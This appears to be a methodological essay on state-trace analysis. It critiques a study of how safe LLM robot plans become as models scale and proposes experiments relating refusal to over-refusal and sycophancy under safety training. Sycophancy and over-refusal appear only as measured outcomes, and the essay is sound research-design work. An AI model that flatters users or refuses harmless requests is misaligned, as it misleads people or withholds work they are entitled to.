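Some studies of released models make claims about rates of improvement, which ranks don't measure. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write plans for robots. A typical task is to put down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. A program checked each plan.

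Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while the share that both worked and were safe rose by 12.0 points. Zhang and colleagues divide the second increase by the first and conclude that safety improves at roughly half the rate of planning ability (0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.55).

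The interval covers the uncertainty from having only 18 models, but not the choice of metric. Comparing two Llama 3.1 models shows how much that choice matters. Between the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, working plans rose from 3.9% to 52.5%, and safe working plans rose from 1.1% to 21.6%.

| Metric | Gain in working plans | Gain in safe working plans | Second gain divided by first |
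|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 48.6 | 20.5 | 0.42 |
| Log-odds | 3.30 | 3.21 | 0.97 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 2.60 | 2.98 | 1.15 |

Safety improves at less than half the rate of planning, at about the same rate or slightly faster, depending on the row. (The small model produced only about a dozen safe plans, so the last two rows are imprecise.)

A plan counts as safe only if it works, so the rate of safe plans can't exceed the rate of working plans. If 45% of working plans were safe at every model size, the ratio of the safe rate's slope to the working rate's slope would be 0.45 in percentage points and 1 on a logarithmic metric. We would therefore expect a ratio of about one half in percentage points if larger models produced more working plans and the safe share stayed the same.

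The two slopes do give good reason to worry about the consequences of using larger planners, at least on these tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose because they were hard. For each tenfold increase in size, 26.8 more plans per hundred work but only 12.0 more both work and are safe, so 14.8 more work but are dangerous.

To separate caution from competence, they also measured "safety intention", the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they would work. It ranged only from 38% to 57% across the open models. They call this nearly flat, but it rises by 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, and its rank correlation with size is about 0.58. A completely flat outcome would be flat on every metric, so its contrast with planning ability, which clearly rises, would remain under any rescaling. When both outcomes rise, some choice of metrics makes them rise at the same rate, so "nearly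 flat" is a borderline claim.

Most of that rise comes from the four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, all of which scored below 46%. Among the 14 models with at least 70 billion, the rank correlation is only about 0.14, and differences other than size matter more. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in one 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised its safety intention score from 46% to 57%, and three proprietary reasoning models from 2025 scored between 71% and 81%.

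## State-trace analysis: a test that uses only order

Zhang and colleagues compared the slopes of two trends, one for working plans and one for safe working plans, and the ratio of those slopes depended on the metric. Psychologists also often compare two outcomes, for example to learn whether noise disrupts recall and recognition in the same way. In 1979 Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis, which makes such comparisons without using slopes. A researcher plots one outcome against the other, with one point per experimental condition, and checks whether the conditions come in the same order on both.

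State-trace analysis tests whether a single latent variable could be driving two outcomes, whereas the direction checks for removable interactions test whether two factors could have additive effects on one outcome.

### One latent variable gives one curve

In a hypothetical experiment, people study word pairs for one, two or four seconds in a noisy or quiet room. They then try to recall the second word of each pair, and later try to recognise it in a list.

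| Condition | Recall | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1 second | 5% | 54% |
| Quiet, 1 second | 10% | 60% |
| Noise, 2 seconds | 14% | 66% |
| Quiet, 2 seconds | 22% | 74% |
| Noise, 4 seconds | 30% | 80% |
| Quiet, 4 seconds | 45% | 88% |

As study time grows, noise lowers recall by 5, 8 and 15 percentage points but recognition by 6, 8 and 8. Measured this way, noise seems to affect recall differently from recognition. Psychologists call such a contrast a dissociation and have often treated it as evidence of separate mental processes. But both columns rise from each row to the next, so the six conditions lie on one rising curve.

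A single latent variable, such as the strength of a memory, is enough to produce that pattern. Let θ be the strength in a given condition, and let recall be f(θ) and recognition g(θ), where f and g are strictly increasing. If recall is higher in condition 1 than in condition 2,

f(θ₁) > f(θ₂),

then θ₁ > θ₂, because f is increasing. It follows that

g(θ₁) > g(θ₂),

because g is increasing too. So the condition with higher recall always has higher recognition. The proof works without knowing f or g, which may have quite different shapes, and it still holds after a monotone transformation of either outcome.

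The converse is also true. Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove in *State trace analysis* that if no pair of conditions reverses, one latent variable could have produced the data, provided that f and g may have flat stretches. Their proof uses the sum of the two scores as θ. If one condition has a higher sum than another but lower recall, its recognition must be higher, which would be a reversal. So without reversals, recall never falls as the sum rises, and by the same argument neither does recognition.

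The sign of failure is a pair of conditions in which one outcome rises while the other falls. Suppose recognition after four seconds in noise were 70% instead of 80%. Compared with two seconds in quiet, recall would be higher (30% against 22%) but recognition lower (70% against 74%). No single memory strength can be both greater and smaller than another, so one such pair among the 15 in this experiment would be enough to reject the model. (If one outcome counted errors, the curve would normally fall, and the sign of failure would be a pair in which both outcomes rise.)

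Many published dissociations are weaker than this, because the factor changes one outcome but has no detectable effect on the other. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) point out in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* that such a result lies exactly on the boundary. If the undetected effect is a tiny change in the opposite direction, the pair is a reversal, and if it is a tiny change in the same direction, the pair fits one curve. Borderline interactions have the same weakness.

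### Spreading the points out

The invented experiment has to vary study time, even if the researcher cares only about noise. Otherwise there would be only two points, one for noise and one for quiet, and because noise lowers both outcomes, a rising curve would always fit them. Prince, Brown and Heathcote (2012), in *The Design and Analysis of State-Trace Experiments*, call a factor like study time the trace factor, because it spreads the points out so that each noise level traces its own curve.

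The two curves must also overlap on at least one outcome. Suppose the noise were so loud that even the best noise condition scored below the worst quiet condition on both tests. One rising curve could then pass through all the noise points and then all the quiet ones, so the data would fit one latent variable even if noise had affected recall and recognition through entirely different processes.

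Even when the curves overlap, the test can miss a difference if the points are too far apart. Suppose that at equal levels of recall, recognition is 4 points higher in quiet than in noise, and that recognition rises by 0.8 points for each point of recall. A noise condition then reveals the gap only if its recall is higher than that of some quiet condition by less than 5 points (4/0.8). If the difference in recall is 5 points or more, recognition in noise is at least as high as in quiet, and the pair no longer reverses. It therefore helps to choose study times that give nearly equal recall in noise and in quiet. Ashby and Bamber mention later work by Bamber on adaptive methods, which search for reversing pairs by choosing new conditions as the results come in.

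### Telling reversals from noise

Measured scores contain error, so some pairs will reverse by chance even when one latent variable drives both outcomes. *A statistical test of the equality of latent orders* (Kalish, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test that accounts for this error, and *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied it to dozens of published datasets. The test first finds the set of scores that is closest to the data while keeping the conditions in the same order on both outcomes. The distance between those scores and the data measures the misfit.

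In the altered example, two seconds in quiet gives 22% recall and 74% recognition, while four seconds in noise gives 30% recall and 70% recognition. Suppose every score has a standard error of 2 points. Setting both recognition scores to 72% removes the reversal and moves each score by one standard error. Setting both recall scores to 26% also removes it but moves each score by two standard errors, so the test uses the smaller adjustment, to recognition. The strength of the evidence for a reversal is therefore limited by the less reliable of its two differences.

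The researcher then simulates many experiments from the fitted scores and counts how often the misfit is at least as large as in the real data. Here that would happen a little under a tenth of the time, so the data would not rule out one latent variable.

A large p-value doesn't show that there is one curve, since a small or noisy study would also tend to produce a large p-value. Bayes factors, which Prince and colleagues introduced to state-trace analysis, can provide evidence for one curve as well as against it. They measure how much the data change the odds that the conditions have the same order on both outcomes.

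The Bayes factor depends heavily on those starting odds. Four conditions can come in 24 orders on each outcome, which gives 576 combinations, and the two orders agree in only 24 of them. If all combinations are equally likely at the start, the odds are 23 to 1 against agreement. If the data then raise the probability of agreement to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1 in favour, the Bayes factor is 23 × 19, or 437. But researchers often know some of the order in advance. In an experiment on memory for objects, Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019), in *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*, could assume which of their four conditions would score lowest and which highest. That left two possible orders per outcome and four combinations, two of which agree. The starting odds are then even, and a final probability of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 19. Researchers therefore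 need to decide which orders are plausible before they look at the results.

Prince and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for each person separately. Combining them into one figure for a group assumes that either everyone has one curve or everyone has more than one. Davis-Stober, Morey and colleagues (2016), in *Bayes Factors for State-Trace Analysis*, added a way to test that assumption.

Averaging over a mixed group can also create a reversal that no individual shows. Suppose half of a group scores 5% on recall and 54% on recognition, and the other half scores 45% and 88%. Both halves lie on the original curve, but their average is 25% and 71%. Compared with a uniform group at 22% and 74%, the mixed group has higher recall and lower recognition. Stephens and colleagues report a real case in which the results of an experiment on delayed feedback seemed to require more than one latent variable,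 but a later analysis traced them to averaging over people who had learned the task well and people who had not.

Sadil and colleagues identified another source of error in most existing tests, which treated the errors in the two outcomes as independent. These errors can be correlated because both outcomes usually come from the same people and often from the same items. For example, people who concentrate on recall may neglect recognition, and common words are easier to recall but harder to recognise than rare ones.

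Correlated errors can greatly change how often false reversals occur. If two conditions are identical and the errors on the two measures are independent and normally distributed, the measures put the conditions in opposite orders half the time. If the errors have a correlation of r, the probability of a reversal is arccos(r)/π, which is two thirds for r = −0.5 and one third for r = 0.5, so negative correlations produce more false reversals. In Sadil and colleagues' simulations, the test by Kalish and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis of one latent variable more often when the errors were negatively correlated. Sadil and colleagues' own model estimates separate correlations for people, items and individual trials, and then compares how well a single order and two different orders predict the data. In their experiment on memory for objects, both methods rejected a single latent variable.

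### How many dissociations disappeared

Stephens and colleagues used Kalish and colleagues' test to re-examine experiments that prominent researchers had cited as evidence for two kinds of mental process.

One group of experiments concerned reasoning, which many psychologists divide into fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In a typical experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, either under time pressure or without it. Time pressure made them rely less on validity and more on whether the conclusion was believable, which seemed to show a shift to intuitive thinking. The two outcomes in a state-trace plot can be the same score measured in two situations, so Stephens and colleagues plotted the share of arguments accepted under time pressure against the share accepted without it, with one point for each combination of validity and believability. The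 four points lay very close to one rising curve, so a single variable, such as the apparent strength of an argument, could explain them.

Most of the reasoning papers didn't report how much people's scores varied, so Stephens and colleagues repeated the tests with three assumed standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, 6 of 16 datasets needed more than one latent variable, but none did with 0.20 or 0.30. In comparable studies that reported standard deviations, the averages were between 0.15 and 0.25, so 0.10 was optimistically low.

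The other group concerned how people learn to sort things into categories, such as striped patches that differ in the width and angle of their stripes. In a rule-based task, a simple verbal rule works, such as "wide stripes belong in category A." In an information-integration task, the learner has to combine width and angle in a way that is hard to put into words. According to COVIS, a theory that the psychologist Gregory Ashby helped develop, people learn rule-based tasks with a verbal system and information-integration tasks with a habit-like one.

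| Claimed effect of the factor | Datasets | More than one latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on information-integration learning | 40 | 7 |
| Mainly on rule-based learning | 10 | 2 |
| Different for each, often opposite | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 10 |

About three of the 63 tests would be significant by chance. The third row is the most surprising, because opposite effects are what produce a reversal. The one success there came from an experiment in which pressure to win a bonus for oneself and a partner improved information-integration learning and impaired rule-based learning. But eight of the 13 datasets in that row are different pairings of tasks from a single paper, so the row provides much less evidence than 13 independent datasets would.

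These counts show that published data rarely rule out a single latent variable, which doesn't mean that a single latent variable is usually the truth. The experimenters designed their studies to find ordinary interactions, and Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that some had too few conditions for a fair state-trace test. The time-pressure experiment, for example, had only four conditions.

### The dispute over what the plots mean

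Ashby had already criticised the method in 2014. Dunn and colleagues summarise the criticisms as three claims: that models with several latent variables can produce a single curve, that the plot can't show how many mental systems exist, and that the tests miss real departures from one curve.

Dunn and colleagues accept that several latent variables can produce one curve, and they describe three ways this can happen. First, the factors in an experiment may affect only one of the variables. Second, both outcomes may depend on the same combination of variables. Suppose people have to say whether a faint light appeared, and their answers depend on their eyesight and on their willingness to say yes. If the light appears on half the trials, the share of correct answers is (1 + q)/2, where q is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so plotting the share of correct answers against q always gives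 one curve. Third, the factors may move the latent variables in step, for instance if people always adjust their willingness to say yes to suit how well they can see the light.

On this view, one curve is still informative, because it means the experiment did not move several latent variables in separate ways. Such coincidences also become less likely as a researcher tries more factors. Sadil and colleagues cite a case where adding factors changed the answer. An earlier study had tested two factors at different levels of a third and found a single curve for each of the two. When Jang, Lee and Huber (2019) analysed all three factors together, the points no longer fitted one curve.

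Dunn and colleagues replied to the criticism about statistical power that their own experiment on delayed feedback had detected more than one latent variable, so the tests don't always miss departures from a single latent variable. This defence is weak because one detection is little evidence of how often a test succeeds, and later work attributed this result to mixing good and poor learners.

Researchers also disagree about whether to assume that both outcomes are monotone in the latent variable. In one model of category learning, a person divides attention between two features, such as width and angle. As attention to width rises from 0 to 100%, performance on a rule about width keeps improving, while performance on a task that needs both features improves until attention to width reaches 50% and then declines. A single variable therefore produces a curve that rises and then falls, and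 a test for reversals would wrongly indicate more than one variable. Ashby and Bamber note that Bamber's original method doesn't need monotonicity, because one latent variable gives some kind of curve while two or more can fill an area. With three outcomes, researchers could distinguish one, two, and three or more variables. But with only a few noisy points, they can rarely tell whether the points lie on a bent curve or fill an area. Dunn and colleagues defend the assumption, arguing that a score is a poor measure if it can fall while the quantity it measures rises. A reversal could therefore come from more than one latent variable or from an outcome that isn't monotone.

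Both sides agree that the plot doesn't count systems. Ashby and Bamber support this with a proof. They call a model a single system if changing any one of its parameters changes performance on both tasks or on neither. For any plotted points (x, y), let the parameters be θ₁ = x + y and θ₂ = x − y. Then

x = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and y = (θ₁ − θ₂)/2,

so each parameter affects both outcomes, and this single system reproduces the plot exactly. They also construct a model with two systems that reproduces any plot from a single-system model. The equivalence excludes only plots with horizontal or vertical stretches, where one outcome changes and the other stays exactly constant.

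Artificial neural networks illustrate the same point. *State-Trace Analysis: Dissociable Processes in a Connectionist Network?* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2015) simulated learning in a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. Changing the learning rate produced more than one curve, although psychologists generally regard this network as a single system. A simpler, one-layer network produced a single curve. The extra curves make sense if changing the learning rate affects the two outcomes differently from training for longer, but they don't mean that the network contains a second learning system.

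Ashby (2019) objected in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* that Stephens and colleagues had interpreted single curves as support for a single learning system, when such curves are equally consistent with two latent variables or ten. Stephens and colleagues had preferred the single-process account as more parsimonious, but Ashby argued that parsimony depends on the number of free parameters, not the number of systems. The reply, *State-trace analysis* (2020), describes many of the dissociations as consistent with one latent variable, a claim the method can support.

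Ashby also argued that many individually weak results can together be strong evidence, just as 63 heads in a row suggest a biased coin. COVIS had predicted many of the dissociations in advance. Dunn and colleagues had earlier replied to a similar argument, saying that even a hundred dissociations do not support several systems if each dissociation is consistent with one curve.

This reply is incomplete, because results that each fit a single curve may not fit one when combined. Suppose delayed feedback lowers scores by 10 points on an information-integration task and 2 on a rule-based task, while a simultaneous memory task lowers them by 2 and 10. One latent variable can account for either result alone. But if both experiments use the same tasks and start from the same scores, the two impaired conditions form a reversed pair. COVIS predicts this kind of contrast. An experiment that varied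 both factors would test this prediction much more directly than separate analyses of each dataset.

### What one curve leaves open

A single curve means one latent variable, θ, can explain both outcomes. The experimental factors need not have additive effects on θ, because the proof places no restriction on how they determine it.

The effects in the invented memory experiment could be additive. Numbering the conditions from 1 to 6 in the order of the table gives a possible scale for memory strength, on which quiet always adds 1 and each doubling of study time adds 2. Suppose instead that the scores in the two four-second conditions were swapped, so that people scored 45% and 88% in noise but 30% and 80% in quiet. The plot would contain the same six points, and they would still lie on one curve. But noise would now weaken memory after one or two seconds of study and strengthen it after four,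 and no change of metric could remove that interaction.

The state-trace test can't distinguish these two cases because, unlike the direction checks, it doesn't use the labels for the study time and noise level that produced each point. When all the points lie on one strictly rising curve, the conditions have the same order on both outcomes, so the direction checks give the same result for both. Any interaction is then removable in both outcomes or in neither. For instance, a single curve for refusal and over-refusal would be compatible with safety training that strengthens a disposition to refuse in small models and weakens it in large ones.

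## How a state-trace experiment on safety training could be run

Nobody appears to have published a state-trace study of a language model, so the design here is a proposal. The closest precedent is the simulation by Yeates and colleagues, in which a small recurrent network with no safety training learned sequences.

A researcher would take pretrained models of different sizes from one family, give them all the same safety training and test each at several doses of that training. Each combination of size and dose gives one point on the state-trace plot, with the share of harmful requests the model refuses on the horizontal axis and the over-refusal rate on the vertical axis. If one latent variable, such as a general disposition to refuse, drives both rates, the points should lie on one rising curve.

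Dose is the trace factor. Early examples often change a model more than later ones, so each dose should be a multiple of the one before, such as 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples. Prince and colleagues recommend three or four levels with roughly equal steps in performance, and a pilot run can show which doses produce them. The models don't all need the same doses. If the large model learns faster, giving it smaller doses brings the two sets of points closer together.

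Two model sizes are enough for the plot, but with a third, researchers can also test additivity. Canale recommends using at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range and leaving out any model too weak for the task.

Both axes should measure refusals. The judges in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* sorted replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, because a model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, for instance by correcting a hateful premise. A recipe that teaches such answers could make the model safer while lowering its refusal rate, and refusal would then no longer rise steadily with the disposition it is supposed to measure. The experiment therefore needs a recipe that teaches plain refusals.

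### One curve or two

The table gives invented results for two models. The last two columns are alternative outcomes for the large model's over-refusal rate.

| Dose (examples) | Small: harmful refused | Small: harmless refused | Large: harmful refused | Large: harmless refused, case A | Large: harmless refused, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 2% | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| 400 | 45% | 5% | 60% | 9% | 3% |
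| 1,600 | 70% | 12% | 80% | 18% | 6% |
| 6,400 | 85% | 22% | 92% | 30% | 10% |

In case A, going from the lowest dose to the highest raises refusals of harmful requests by 65 percentage points in the small model and 62 in the large one. It raises over-refusal by 20 points in the small model and 27 in the large one. A researcher comparing these gains might conclude that training makes the large model needlessly cautious, since its refusals of harmful requests rise slightly less and its over-refusal rises more.

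But all eight conditions lie on one curve. When they are sorted by how often the models refuse harmful requests (20, 30, 45, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 92%), their over-refusal rates also rise at every step (2, 3, 5, 9, 12, 18, 22 and 30%). The large model is further along the curve at each dose. As far as these points can show, the two models have the same over-refusal rate when they refuse harmful requests equally often.

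In case B, a single curve no longer fits all eight conditions. After 6,400 examples, the large model refuses more harmful requests than the small one (92% against 85%) but fewer harmless ones (10% against 22%). The two refusal rates are in opposite order like this in five of the 28 pairs of conditions. They still have a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight conditions, so a strong correlation is poor evidence for a single latent variable.

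This plot has a long history outside state-trace analysis as the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which shows how often a detector catches its targets against how often it raises a false alarm. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, a study of how people rate sentences, notes that a state trace generalises the ROC curve. Here, refusing a harmful request is a catch and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm, so Case B can be interpreted as the large model being better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

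### What each result would mean

A single curve would mean that one latent variable is enough to explain both rates, not that only one thing changed inside the models. Signal detection theory measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case by

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate to a position on a standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. In case A, d′ rises steadily along the curve from 1.2 to 1.9. On this measure, the models get better at telling requests apart as they become more willing to refuse. The two changes go together so closely that the plot can't separate them.

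The experiment could also miss a modest difference between the models. At 1,600 examples, the large model refuses 80% of harmful requests, between the small model's points at 70% and 85%. Any over-refusal rate between 12% and 22% would have fit the curve there. A straight line between the small model's two points gives about 19%, so the large model's rate could have been six points lower without producing a reversal. Testing more doses would narrow the range of rates that fit.

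A researcher could also plot the same runs with a different pair of outcomes. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, uses this approach. If the first two outcomes lay on one curve only because they depend on the same combination of latent variables, a second pair will probably depend on a different combination. For safety training, the second pair could be refusals of fraud requests and refusals of weapons requests. If those points don't fit one curve, the original curve didn't come from a single latent variable.

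A second curve, as in case B, would mean size changes the balance between the two rates in a way that extra training doesn't reproduce, at least over the doses tested. The cause could be a second latent variable or, as *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes, an outcome that isn't monotone.

A second curve could reflect a difference in general capability that existed before safety training, so it would not show that the training works differently in larger models. A larger model may be better at interpreting requests. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, a weak model may react to the word "kill", while a stronger one treats the request as an ordinary technical question. The same training could therefore produce two curves even if it strengthened the disposition to refuse equally in both models.

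A researcher can test this explanation by having each pretrained model sort the test requests into harmful and harmless, with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the curves merge when the plot includes only requests that both models sort reliably, differences in understanding are probably enough to explain the gap. Another test keeps size fixed and varies capability. The OLMo models come with checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, so a researcher could give the same safety training to an early and a late checkpoint of one model. If the late checkpoint has the better curve, more pretraining can produce a second curve without more parameters.

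Even in case B, deciding whether training improves discrimination *more* in the large model means comparing two differences, and the result depends on the metric. From the lowest dose to the highest, d′ rises by 0.6 in the small model and by 0.9 in the large one. But because d′ rises with dose at both sizes and is higher in the large model at every dose, some other metric would make the two improvements equal.

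### Reading Canale's transfer results in the same way

Canale's pilot measured how correcting one behaviour changed the others and how many examples each correction needed. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed those two rates (−2 and 0). Each figure is an average over model sizes, with one run per size.

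On their own, the first two figures are consistent with one latent variable, such as a tendency to choose the answer a well-behaved assistant would give. But if there is only one variable, the two kinds of training must also rank in the same order on both outcomes. Untrained models gave risky answers 37–48% of the time, so a 16-point fall from truthfulness training leaves more than 20%. Models that met Canale's target through disposition training gave risky answers 5% of the time or less. Disposition training would therefore also have to leave no more false answers than truthfulness training, for which the target was 10%.

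The average fall of 14 points doesn't show how far each model fell. A fall of that size reaches 10% only in a model that starts at 24% or below, and the smallest model started at 53%. The largest started at 12%, so it couldn't have fallen by 14 points. A single variable could explain the results only if disposition training left no more false answers than truthfulness training at every model size, so one clear exception would rule that explanation out.

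Such an exception would be unsurprising, since each kind of training uses its own kind of question. A single curve would also be ambiguous because, as Canale notes, the models may partly have adapted to the two-answer format. Whatever the number of latent variables, the transfer suggests, as Canale points out, that the costs of correcting several risks don't simply add up.

The sycophancy results are harder to reconcile with one latent variable. The table combines Canale's untrained rates with the likely result of training the largest model against sycophancy.

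| Condition | Agreement with the user | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, untrained | 61% | 53% |
| 72B, untrained | 96% | 12% |
| 72B, trained against sycophancy | At most 55% | Near 12%, if it changed by about the average |

The larger untrained model agrees with the user more and gives fewer false answers. One latent variable could produce this only if less agreement goes with more false answers, which is a falling curve. After sycophancy training, the 72-billion-parameter model agrees less than the smallest untrained model, so it should give at least as many false answers as that model, 53% or more. If its rate really stayed near 12%, its result is far from that curve.

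The weak point is the comparison between 61% and 55% agreement. Intermediate model sizes could provide a stronger test. Suppose an untrained middle-sized model agrees with the user 85% of the time and gives 30% false answers. Both 72-billion-parameter models give fewer false answers than this, but the untrained one agrees more often and the trained one agrees less often. No monotone curve, rising or falling, can pass through all three points.

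The missing figures are the false-answer rate at each size after sycophancy training and the sycophancy rate after the other two kinds of training, with their standard errors. Canale has posted the metrics of every run, which may fill some of these gaps without new training. If the pattern holds, the natural explanation involves two variables. Larger models recall more facts and infer what a user thinks more accurately, while sycophancy training changes how far they defer to that user.

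### Choosing the requests

Using different prompts for the two outcomes avoids one source of the correlated errors that Sadil and colleagues warn about. Harmful and harmless requests are different prompts, but they can be closely related. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar structures, so an odd phrase that appears in both may affect a model's response to each. A researcher could take the harmful requests from half of the pairs and the harmless ones from the other half.

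The harmless requests must also be difficult enough that models refuse some of them. On OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that look suspicious, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found an over-refusal rate of 11.1% for Llama-3-8B but only 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. On XSTest, the rates were 4.2% and 0.4%. At 0.8%, a test with 500 requests yields about four refusals, too few to put several doses in order. Similarly, if a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests, it complies with too few to order the doses. Researchers can use models outside the experiment to choose requests of suitable difficulty, because choosing them with a model under study might favour that model's size.

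A result from one set of requests may also not hold for others. In its 2026 work on automated alignment research, Anthropic measured each failure with prompts that differed in source and framing, and kept a separate benchmark hidden from the automated researcher. A state-trace study could likewise repeat the plot on a second set of requests not used to choose the doses.

Averaging over requests causes no problem if one latent variable describes a model's behaviour on all of them. The chance of refusing each request then rises with that variable, so the average over a fixed set rises too. The average can mislead when safety training covers some topics better than others. Suppose one model refuses 70% of harmful and 12% of harmless requests on both fraud and weapons. A second model refuses 30% of harmful and 3% of harmless requests on fraud, but 92% and 30% on weapons. All these points lie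 on the curve from case A, yet on average the second model refuses fewer harmful requests (61%) and more harmless ones (16.5%) than the first, which is a reversal.

Plotting each topic separately would reveal this. Another approach is to model the differences between requests directly. Rouder, Morey and Pratte (2015) warn that items vary as well as people, and that conclusions from pooled data can be unreliable when the underlying model is nonlinear. Pooling doesn't always distort the result, though. Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010) used a model with item differences to check a well-known asymmetry in ROC curves for recognition memory, and found that averaging over items had not caused it.

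### Runs, tuning and statistical power

Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds. Variation between runs matters less here than in an ordinary comparison of gains. If one run produces a model that refuses more of everything, its point moves along the curve as if the dose had been higher, which can help fill gaps between doses. Only variation that moves a point off the curve can create or hide a reversal. The researcher should plot each run separately, because averaging runs can also move a point off the curve.

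The same reasoning applies to tuning. A learning rate that is too low for the large model may act like a smaller dose, which moves the point along the curve. But a setting that damages the model's ability to understand requests can move the point off the curve. To tell these apart, the researcher can train each model size with two or three learning rates and check whether the results fall on the same curve. A general-knowledge test at every dose would help detect such damage.

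Training a separate copy of the model for each dose would keep one unlucky start from affecting all four points. With doses of 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples, separate runs require 8,500 examples per seed instead of 6,400, about a third more. Three sizes, four doses and five seeds would make 60 runs. Canale's 67 planned runs on models of up to 72 billion parameters took 68 GPU-hours, so the training may be affordable. Testing would probably take longer than Canale's, because the models have to write replies and a judge has to classify them, while Canale's tests needed only the probabilities of two answer letters.

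Adding requests does not compensate for having too few runs. In case B, the clearest reversal depends on the difference between harmful refusal rates of 85% and 92%. With 500 independent requests per model, that difference is 3.5 standard errors if the choice of requests is the only source of error. If runs also deviate from the curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the harmful refusal rate, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors with one run per condition. An unlimited number of requests would raise that only to about 1.6, while five runs per condition with 500 requests would raise it to 2.5.

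Reversals at low doses are much harder to establish. At 400 examples, it would take about 1,700 harmless requests for the difference between 5% and 3% over-refusal to reach three standard errors, before counting variation between runs. A researcher could simulate both cases in advance and choose enough runs and requests for the statistical test to usually give the right answer.

If refusals rise with dose in both models, the eight conditions (four per model) can be ordered in 70 ways on each outcome. In a Bayesian analysis that treats every pair of orders as equally likely, the prior odds would be 69 to 1 against the two outcomes having the same order.

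### Adding a test of additivity

A single curve leaves open whether the effects of size and dose are additive, so the researcher can add a double-cancellation test with at least three sizes and three doses.

The doses that suit a state-trace plot may be too far apart for this test. In the invented table, the small model at each dose after the first refuses more harmful requests than the large model does at the previous dose (45% against 30%, 70% against 60% and 85% against 80%). If a medium-sized model falls between the small and large models at every dose, the data can't fail the test, because a metric on which each step in dose adds 10 and each step in size adds 1 puts every condition in the right order.

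Failure becomes possible when the doses are closer together. The next table adds a medium model and a dose of 200 examples to the harmful refusal rates, and keeps the small and large models' rates at 100 and 400 examples.

| Model | 100 examples | 200 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 24% | 45% |
| Medium | 28% | 40% | 50% |
| Large | 30% | 54% | 60% |

Refusal rates rise with dose at every model size and with model size at every dose, but they fail double cancellation, so no metric makes the effects of dose and size additive. The large model at 200 examples refuses more than the medium one at 400 (54% against 50%), and the medium model at 100 refuses more than the small one at 200 (28% against 24%). If the effects were additive, the large model at 100 examples would therefore refuse more than the small one at 400, but it refuses less (30% against 45%).

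If these points also lay on a single state-trace curve, one latent variable would be enough to explain both kinds of refusal, but size and dose could not have additive effects on it. That would be much better evidence than a second curve that the effect of safety training depends on model size. However, two of the comparisons in this example show differences of only four percentage points, and it would take about 2,800 requests for both differences to be at least three standard errors.

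The additivity test is also more sensitive to tuning than the state-trace plot. A learning rate that acts like a smaller dose keeps each point on the state-trace curve but changes where the points for 200 and 400 examples fall on it. Double cancellation depends on which point belongs to which dose, so the researcher has to tune the recipe at every model size before running this test. If the state-trace plot supports a single curve, the researcher can use either outcome to order the conditions. At high doses, where models refuse nearly all harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests may give the more reliable order.
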